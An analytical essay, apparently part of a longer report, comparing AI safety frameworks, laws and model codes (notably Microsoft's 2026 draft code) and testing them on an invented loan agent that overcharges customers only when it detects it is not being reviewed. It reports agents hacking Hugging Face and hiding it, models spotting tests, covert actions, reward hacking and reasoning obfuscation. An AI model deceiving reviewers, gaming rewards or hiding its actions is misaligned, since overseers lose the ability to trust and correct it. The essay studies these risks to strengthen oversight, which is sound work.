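Microsoft published its framework in February 2025 to keep a promise it had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, but nobody had the power to penalise a company that broke any of these commitments.

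The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a framework that covers four risks: weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. They should also consider tendencies such as deception, resistance to having goals modified, and discriminatory bias as possible sources of risk. This list includes central concerns of both research communities. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers under these parts of the Act.

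California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company could evade oversight. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

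State law addressed deceptive AI before the main principles of Microsoft or Google did. But SB 53 lets developers set the thresholds, and a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

The month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released a third version of its safety policy that dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public roadmap of safety goals.

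Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while the rest continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the world may be no safer. This is a serious argument, and OpenAI's 2025 framework had already made some allowance for it by letting the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But competition was the main reason to have a binding promise. Turner's objection to Google's revised principles, that a commitment made in advance is most useful when the company would rather not keep it, also applies here.

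By September 2026, the heads of the leading laboratories were asking everyone to show restraint. According to Tilo (2026), in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*, Amodei wanted companies to pace development, without halting training, so that they had time to align and safeguard their models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed.

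### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This was the clearest public example of alignment tests affecting a release. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

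OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model tended to behave. Anthropic's decision in 2025 was different because Claude Opus 4 had been too helpful with a dangerous subject, and Anthropic could release it behind a filter.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. In July, roughly 700 of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had at times tried to hide what they had done, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Tilo adds that they had escaped from a controlled test environment. A model that exceeds its permissions is also a poor product for companies that want it to work unsupervised. Still, the decision would be just as useful as a precedent if the motive were commercial.

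GPT-6.1 Astra's failure on the alignment tests is limited evidence that such tests can catch deceptive alignment, because a model that recognised the tests and behaved well would have passed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #195* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. If a later model does better on the tests, OpenAI may have corrected the behaviour, or the model may have become better at recognising tests. Telling these apart would require other evidence, such as records of the model's conduct in real use.

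### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

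Under all the frameworks, developers mostly judge their own results, a weakness that outside auditors could address. But the six companies, which do not include Microsoft, will have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due.

### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

A framework sets out when a company's staff should add safeguards. A code for a model describes how the model should behave, and developers use it to train the model. The method dates from 2022, when Anthropic researchers had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. They trained the model on the improved answers. Then a model compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and the researchers used its choices to reward the model in further training.

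Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) quotes the constitution's statement that Claude is its "primary audience". Anthropic explains its reasons at length, hoping that Claude will apply them sensibly in situations that no rule covers. When considerations conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which here means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. It may object to an instruction and refuse to take part, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to prevent its own correction or shutdown.

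OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, reads more like a rulebook. Its chain of command ranks OpenAI's rules above instructions from developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. Since 2025 it has prohibited models from adopting goals of their own, such as preserving themselves or evading shutdown. An agent must also work within an agreed scope, which includes a point at which it must stop until a person renews its permission.

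Unlike Microsoft's and Google's principles, these texts address the system's honesty, the goals it pursues and how it responds to being stopped. However, they describe the model a company wants, and the company still has to find out whether the model it built fits that description.

### Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct

Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own MAI models, published a draft of its code of conduct on 14 September 2026. Its chief executive is Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the first chairs of the Partnership on AI. According to BNN Bloomberg, he called the Hugging Face hack "a warning shot", although work on the code had begun five or six months earlier.

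The term "humanist" comes from Suleyman's earlier essay for Microsoft AI, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He wanted very advanced AI that works on particular problems within limits, not "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy." One reader, who shared the essay on the forum LessWrong in a post titled *towards humanist superintelligence*, expected some people to accuse Suleyman of safety washing but thought the essay was an honest attempt to grapple with the future.

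The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Its single overriding objective is that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI". The most detailed account of its rules comes from Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, written for companies that buy AI. Those on human control include the following:

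- A model must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown.
- It must not obscure the record of its actions or hide information from human auditors.
- Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and the model may not continue or restart after that without new authorisation.
- A model with access to a computer system should have only the privileges it needs, and should bring lasting operations to people's attention before it runs them.
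- Web pages, files, the output of tools and messages from other AI systems have no authority over it by default.

*Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) describes the openness rule as a ban on models hiding their reasoning, and BNN Bloomberg reports that models must communicate in ways people can understand. The code also has more familiar prohibitions. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that models must not help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, produce violent or sexually explicit content, or carry out offensive hacking.

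The code ranks above the policies of the "operator", the organisation that deploys the model, which rank above users' preferences. Suppose a bank uses an MAI agent to reduce its bad debts by Friday. The bank is the operator, so its policies outrank the wishes of an employee in the collections department, and an instruction hidden in a debtor's email has no authority. The agent should have permission to delete records only if it needs it. If it has that permission, it should give notice before it deletes any. It must stop on Friday, even if it is close to its target.

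If the agent can reach its target only by seriously violating the code of conduct, it must miss the target. Microsoft counts a task completed through such a violation as a failure. This directly responds to reward hacking, at least on paper. Hennis concludes that a model that refuses to finish a job may be working as designed, and that customers' help desk staff should know this before users complain.

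### The consultation and the plan for training

Tilo reports that Microsoft wrote the draft after consulting business leaders and specialists in AI, law, ethics, philosophy, linguistics and public policy, and that it held focus groups with members of the public. Microsoft then gave everyone six weeks to comment. Suleyman named some open questions, including how a model should interact with someone in a sensitive state.

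Microsoft described the code as the main document guiding the training, technical controls and monitoring of MAI models. This role was still planned, since according to the preface the company was not yet using the draft in training. It intended to publish a revised version toward the end of 2026 and use that to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. The draft therefore cannot explain the behaviour of any MAI model already in use when the draft was published.

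### The code and the six principles

Microsoft's six principles still apply, and the code does not replace the rules that teams follow under them. The table compares the principles with the code, using the 2022 Standard where the principles are too general.

| | Six principles and 2022 Standard | Draft code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct it governs | Microsoft's staff | MAI models |
| Systems covered | Microsoft's AI products | MAI models, including in customers' products |
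| Main aim | Six values with no ranking | Human control above all |
| Shutdown | People must know how to interrupt a system | The model must not resist |
| Openness | People should be able to understand the system | The model must not hide its reasoning or actions |
| If a requirement gets in the way | The team consults reviewers and may plan to close the gap later | The model must give up the task |

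The code revives two ideas from Satya Nadella's 2016 essay that Microsoft left out of its 2018 principles: that AI should assist humanity, and that people should be able to undo unintended harm. Eight years later, both ideas are close to the centre of the code, in a form that also applies to a system that might not cooperate.

Microsoft's tone has also changed. Nadella once answered Stephen Hawking's worry about uncontrollable machines with the words "up to us". The company's draft AI code of conduct, as quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026), calls containing, controlling and aligning superintelligent AI "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced".

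### Limits of scope and legal force

Hennis praises the draft because its rules are specific enough to test, but finds its scope narrower than readers would expect from the headlines. The code does not cover other companies' models merely because Microsoft uses or hosts them. One MAI model is built into GitHub Copilot, and the code would apply to that model but not to Copilot itself. Different rules could therefore apply to two features of the same product, and a customer would have to ask which model each feature uses.

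The code also changes no laws or contracts, so a company that deploys an MAI model keeps all its duties under the EU's AI Act. Hennis advises buyers to treat the document as evidence of Microsoft's intentions, not as a control.

Microsoft had conceded much of this in the draft. It calls the code a "north star", not a guarantee of how its models perform today, and notes that classifiers, monitoring and incident-response procedures operate alongside it. That is a reasonable answer about safety, since nobody should rely on one document. But Microsoft would have to publish test results for customers to know whether a particular model obeys the code.

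### The dispute over model welfare

The codes disagree most sharply about whether a model could matter morally. Anthropic describes Claude's moral status as "deeply uncertain" and works on "model welfare" as a precaution. Microsoft's draft says that AI is not conscious and rejects legal personhood and the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights.

Suleyman argues that this is also a question of control. In his view, by using its constitution in training, Anthropic is teaching Claude that it may be conscious and that people may owe it a duty of care. A model trained this way could come to act as if entitled to freedoms and protections. He writes that controlling something more capable than humanity would already be extremely hard, and that controlling something that believes it has rights "may well be impossible."

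Anthropic's constitution contains a reply, which is that the company could train Claude to confidently deny having any moral status, but it does not think the evidence supports that confidence and does not want to train Claude to make claims that go beyond the evidence. This argument rests on honesty, which also matters for alignment. In *towards humanist superintelligence*, a commenter on Suleyman's earlier essay also raised a moral concern, worrying that Suleyman would conclude that there are no valid ethical concerns about how people treat digital minds.

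Suleyman's warning is a testable prediction about what models learn from such training. Developers could train two copies of a model on codes that differ only in their statements about moral status, then compare how often each copy resists correction. Until someone does this, neither company has strong grounds for thinking that its text is safer.

Suleyman also writes that AI systems have no "underlying motivations". This is compatible with his code's rule that they must not resist shutdown, because a system can pursue an outcome without feeling anything about it. The CoinRun agents presumably felt nothing about the right-hand wall, but they still ran towards it. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper and Suleyman agree that a language model has no mind, but he still expects that such a system could escape human control.

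### Whether a written code changes a model

Some alignment researchers doubt that any document can align a model. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* expresses dismay that the state of the art in alignment involves describing, in ordinary language, the personality we want an AI to have. It favors a formal solution to corrigibility but concedes that the field does not seem on track to find one. Until then, developers can at least write down that they want the model to defer to them.

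*Constitutional AI Alignment* is more sympathetic and considers Anthropic's constitution a fine start. Its concern is that much more capable models might ask whether the behaviour people want has a logic behind it or is only a "laundry list", and how much of the list is negotiable. Anthropic's long explanations are partly an attempt to supply that logic. Microsoft's draft lists prohibitions, but its single overriding objective could also supply such a logic.

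There is some evidence that written rules work. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to reason about a short set of principles, including one against covert actions. They then gave the models many chances to secretly break rules or withhold information. The training reduced how often one of the models, o3, did so from 13% of cases to 0.4%. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

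The rule on visible reasoning is the hardest to train a model to follow. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a coding model that cheated on its tests and often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to. When they penalised the model for writing this, it learned to leave it out, and in many cases went on cheating. If Microsoft rewards its models for reasoning that looks compliant, it may get the same result. Microsoft could avoid this by using the reasoning only for monitoring, not for reward, but it would then have to rely on other parts of the training to make the model obey the rule.

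## What the lists leave out, tested on one deceptive agent

One way to compare these documents is to apply several of them to the same product. Suppose a lender wants to release an AI agent that reads loan applications, orders credit checks, decides who gets a loan and at what interest rate, and explains each decision. In the lender's reviews, the agent approves applicants with the same creditworthiness equally often across ethnic groups, keeps their data private and gives accurate reasons.

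The agent has also learned to recognise when it is being reviewed. Test applicants tend to have round incomes and phone numbers that nobody answers, and hundreds of them arrive in one afternoon. When an applicant looks real and seems unlikely to shop around, the agent sometimes charges more than the person qualifies for and leaves this out of its explanation. Nobody asked it to do this. Training rewarded profitable loans and penalised overcharges that a reviewer noticed, so the agent learned to overcharge only when nobody was checking, which is a small-scale form of deceptive alignment.

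Adding more test applicants is a poor way to catch the agent. Let *r* be the share of real customers it overcharges and *d* the chance that it recognises a test applicant. If it treats each applicant independently, the chance that *n* test applicants reveal nothing is

(1 − *r*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

Suppose the agent overcharges 10% of real customers and the lender tests it with 300 test applicants. If the agent could not tell them from customers, it would overcharge about 30 of them. If it recognises 99% of them and charges those correctly, there is a 74% chance that the reviewers see no overcharges. A sample of 300 real loans would still contain about 30 overcharges. The most useful item on any list is therefore one that leads someone to examine real loans.

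### Microsoft's 2022 Standard

If Microsoft had built the agent under its 2022 rules, the fairness goal on allocating resources would have applied, because it explicitly covers finance. The team would have set a limit on how much loan approval rates could differ between groups. The agent would pass this test, and might also pass with real customers, because it overcharges people without refusing them. The team would notice the overcharging only if it had also decided to compare interest rates.

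The transparency rules would not help much. They required the team to check that loan officers and applicants could interpret the system's responses reasonably well, but an explanation can be easy to interpret and still be false.

Under reliability, the team had to check that its test data represented the intended uses, and to describe the planned test environment. A careful team might therefore invent applicants with untidy incomes and working phones, which would lower *d*. But Microsoft was concerned with covering a suitable range of conditions, which a team could do with applicants that the agent still recognises.

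Microsoft's monitoring rules offer the best chance of catching the agent. After release, the team had to keep repeating many of its evaluations and give customers and the public ways to report failures. Rerunning the evaluations on the same test applicants would produce the same results. Checking a sample of real loans could expose the overcharging, but Microsoft let the team decide whether to do this. Complaints would probably reveal little, because the agent picks customers who are unlikely to compare offers.

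### ALTAI

The European expert group's overview of ALTAI, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, encourages organisations to pick the questions that suit their system and to add others. A lender could add a question about whether the agent can recognise a test, but only if somebody there already knew of the problem.

The safety questions reprinted on the web page *Human Agency and Oversight* come close to covering the deceptive agent. One is whether the team has identified possible threats to the system, such as design faults, technical faults and threats from its environment, but here the threat is the system itself. Another is whether the team has a process for continuously measuring and assessing risks. This question has the same weakness as Microsoft's repeated evaluations, since the lender could answer yes and keep using the old test applicants.

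ALTAI also covers traceability and auditability. If the lender logs every decision with the data behind it, an auditor who thought to check interest rates could recalculate what each customer should have paid and expose the agent. But ALTAI is a self-assessment, so there may be no auditor.

### The NIST profile

NIST's generative AI profile has the most promising items of the three general documents. One suggested action is to evaluate a system in real-world scenarios to "reveal issues that might not surface in controlled and optimized testing environments." The loan agent's overcharging fits that description well, although NIST links the action to confabulation, information security and human-AI configuration. If the lender examined the agent's work with real customers, it would have a good chance of finding the overcharges.

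In another action, NIST recommends interpretability and explainability methods to "verify alignment with intended purpose." One of the methods the profile mentions is counterfactual prompts, in which a tester changes one detail of an input and sees whether the output changes. If a tester gave an invented applicant a working phone number and the interest rate rose, the lender would have a strong clue. But the tester would have to think of varying the phone number, just as somebody had to think of moving the coin in CoinRun.

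NIST also warns that tests before release may not match real use, because they rely on laboratory settings and standard benchmarks and because models are sensitive to the wording of prompts. It does not mention that a model might detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, so a lender could follow the advice by varying its tests without making them harder to recognise as tests.

### Google DeepMind's frontier framework

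A frontier safety framework applies to the model an agent is built on. Google DeepMind's framework suits this test because it covers deceptive alignment by name. If the lender had built its agent on a Gemini model, Google would have tested that model for stealth and situational awareness. If the model scored low on these abilities, Google would have added no safeguard against deception. But noticing a dead phone number takes far less ability than secretly undermining human control, so a model well below Google's threshold could still deceive the lender.

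Above that threshold, Google's proposed monitor of the model's reasoning could catch the agent if the agent wrote down that an applicant looked real and would accept a higher rate. However, Google designed the framework for severe harms, and its commitments apply to Google, not to the lender, which might also have no access to the reasoning.

### A wrong goal and a gamed reward

The lists do better when the agent isn't hiding anything, as in goal misgeneralization. Suppose the lender rewarded only correct decisions, but trained the agent on past cases in which the creditworthy applicants were also the ones with complete files. The agent learned to complete files, so it skilfully chases missing documents and then approves the loan. After release, a broker starts preparing perfect files for people who cannot repay, and the agent approves their loans.

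A team following Microsoft's rule on operational factors would catch this before release if it listed file completeness as a factor and tested creditworthy and uncreditworthy people with both complete and incomplete files. ALTAI's heading on accuracy and reliability might prompt a similar test. NIST suggests a system that warns when a model enters a new domain where earlier assumptions may no longer hold, and such a system might detect the broker's arrival. Google's framework would not apply, because completing files is not a dangerous capability.

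Reward hacking could occur if the lender rewards the agent for every loan on which the customer misses no payment in the first 90 days. The agent could learn to set the first payment for day 91. If the lender used the same measure to decide whether to release the agent, the agent would get an excellent score.

Microsoft's team would have had to document how well the model's output represented what it was meant to represent, which might have led someone to question the 90 days. NIST more directly suggests that organisations show that each measure they use before release captures the intended concept. ALTAI's question about an agent learning new ways to score well would not apply if the agent had stopped learning before release. Google's framework again has no relevant threshold.

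A better measure might have its own loophole. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), reward hacking often occurs whether developers write an objective by hand or learn it from data. The paper focuses mainly on the danger of objectives that reward outcomes, since a very capable system may find extreme ways to achieve them. Developers can instead train a system to imitate what people do. An agent that copied experienced loan officers would be less likely to invent the day-91 trick, but it would also copy their prejudices, so the lender would still need its fairness tests.

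| Document | Agent that recognises tests | Wrong goal from a correct reward | Gamed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2022 Standard | Only if monitoring covers real loans | Yes, if the team lists the right factor | Possibly |
| ALTAI | Only if someone audits real decisions | Possibly | No, if learning has stopped |
| NIST profile | Fair chance, through real-world evaluation | Possibly, after release | Probably |
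| Google DeepMind's framework | Only above a high threshold, and if the reasoning reveals it | No | No |

These results are judgements about an invented case. A determined team could do better with any of the documents, and a team that only wanted to complete the paperwork could miss all three problems.

### Covert actions in current models

The loan agent is imaginary, but OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, have measured similar behaviour in real models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) summarises their study, which also produced the anti-scheming training described earlier. The researchers looked for *covert actions*, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus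 4.

They tested whether the training carried over to new situations using 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these independently so that they would not resemble the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

OpenAI also ran a test based on conversations typical of real use, where deception includes ChatGPT saying that it has fixed a user's code when it has not. On this test, the training cut the rate of deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two tests measure different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller. One possible reason is that models behave better in the artificial environments because they recognise them as tests.

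The researchers tested for such an effect directly by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being in a test and less common when they inserted such thoughts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. Ordinary reinforcement learning to improve the models' abilities also made them more aware of tests, as the anti-scheming training had. A lender that buys a more capable model may therefore get one that is better at spotting test applicants.

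The rates do not show how often models deceive people in everyday use, because the researchers designed the environments to bring out the behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI said it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly start scheming in seriously harmful ways. The method also depended on reading the models' private reasoning, which Apollo had special access to. Without that access, most lenders would have to judge an agent by its decisions and explanations.

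The best comparable evidence from 2026 is less precise. Microsoft's researchers found that reasoning models change their behaviour when they detect a test. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests, and the company's agents sometimes tried to hide what they had done in the Hugging Face hack. The last case is the most worrying because the agents were attacking a real company, but an incident does not give a rate to compare with the 13%. None of these cases shows an agent treating reviewers one way and customers another for months, as the loan agent does.

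### Why the lists left it out

Of the three general documents, only the NIST profile gives a reason for leaving out such risks, which is its rule against speculative ones. NIST also described the science of AI measurement and safety as "generally immature". OpenAI explains that a model that has stopped scheming and one that has learned to hide it better look the same from outside, so developers cannot just retrain a model until the bad behaviour disappears. Companies had no reliable test for hidden motives to adopt in 2022 or 2024.

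Still, a list can include risks that cannot be measured. In the same profile, NIST advises organisations to document such risks and explain why they cannot measure them. It could have mentioned hidden goals there. The measurements published in 2025 have also weakened NIST's reason for leaving hidden goals out, and NIST said that future updates might add risks.

Another explanation is that the lists' writers had classifiers in mind. This is an inference, but the wording of Microsoft's 2022 Standard supports it. The Standard told every team to define its system's predictable failures, "including false positive and false negative results", which are the errors a classifier makes when it wrongly answers yes or no. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which appeared in the same month as the Standard, did describe agents that might change strategy under monitoring and hide their deception, because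 deception helped them achieve their goals. But the paper was about future systems, while Microsoft was writing rules for products it already sold. The explanation works less well for NIST, whose 2024 profile was about generative AI.

The checklist writers may also have thought that existing headings covered the matter. Microsoft's reliability rules cover part of goal misgeneralization, and NIST linked its action on verifying a system's purpose to information integrity and harmful bias. But no statement from either organisation confirms this explanation. A reliability heading would also fit the loan agent poorly, because the agent performs very reliably in tests.

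The influence of legal and commercial incentives is harder to document. Microsoft applied its allocation rule to finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance and social welfare, and US law has banned discrimination in several of these areas for decades. Two of the fairness requirements include an instruction for teams to consult their attorney, but none of the requirements on human oversight or reliability do. By contrast, California's law on reporting models that deceive their developers took effect only in 2026. Rakova and colleagues found in interviews that companies mostly acted under outside pressure, which also fits an explanation based on these incentives. But a company might also write strict rules on lending because an unfair refusal does serious harm, so we can't infer Microsoft's motive from this pattern.

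Measurement is the best-documented reason for leaving deception off the lists, though the 2020 and 2022 lists probably omitted it mainly because they focused on classifiers. Neither is a good reason to leave it off a list written in 2026.

### What alignment agendas leave out

Now suppose researchers eliminate the loan agent's deception. It follows the lender's policy exactly, reports honestly on its work and stops when told to. But the lender bases its policy on records from years when it rarely lent in some districts. Rejected applicants have no way to appeal, and the employee who oversees the agent has 40 seconds for each case. The agent could pass an alignment test despite these problems.

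Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe examined this kind of gap in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). They took three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, found a real case that fitted each definition, and asked what made it difficult in practice. They paid particular attention to issues that existing frameworks handled poorly.

Raji and Dobbe start from the 2016 paper's definition of an accident, in which a designer has an objective in mind but the system produces harmful and unexpected results. Amodei and colleagues classified accidents by where in the process things went wrong. When Raji and Dobbe quote this, they add in brackets that the process is "technical AI design". This matters for the cured loan agent, which does what its designers intended. The harm comes from the lender's policy, the missing appeal and the overworked employee, none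 of which is a fault in the technical design.

Dobbe, who trained in control engineering and works on public administration, healthcare and energy systems, returned to the subject in a response to the International AI Safety Report. The title of his paper, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), states his complaint. He draws on system safety, which treats an accident as a failure of a whole organisation and its technology, so an investigator in that tradition would ask who gave the employee 40 seconds.

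Companies' research also seems to follow this pattern. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI, and compared the output of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with that of six US universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to problems in use, such as bias, declined. The paper found large gaps in research on high-risk areas, including healthcare and finance, and on subjects such as misinformation, addictive features and copyright. Because the loan agent works in finance, it would fall into one of those gaps whether or not it was deceptive.

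One reply is that no research agenda has to cover everything, and that Amodei and colleagues deliberately kept accidents separate from fairness and privacy. This division is reasonable as long as somebody does the rest, but Strauss and colleagues found that the largest developers were doing less of it.

A different reply is that critics view safety research too narrowly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic literature review that cites Raji and Dobbe's paper, finds much work on practical problems with current systems and presents AI safety as an extension of older work on making technology safe. This answers the charge that the field studies only distant catastrophes, but it is a weaker answer to Raji and Dobbe because much of that practical work, such as making models robust to attack, is also technical.

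Publication counts are also limited because a company may monitor its products closely without writing papers about it, and it has good reasons to keep customers' data private. But without some other evidence, outsiders cannot tell careful monitoring from none. Strauss and colleagues therefore recommend giving outside researchers more access to data on systems in use. For the lender, this would mean letting an independent researcher examine a sample of real loans, with names removed. The sample could show whether the agent treats some districts unfairly and whether it charges real customers more than test applicants.
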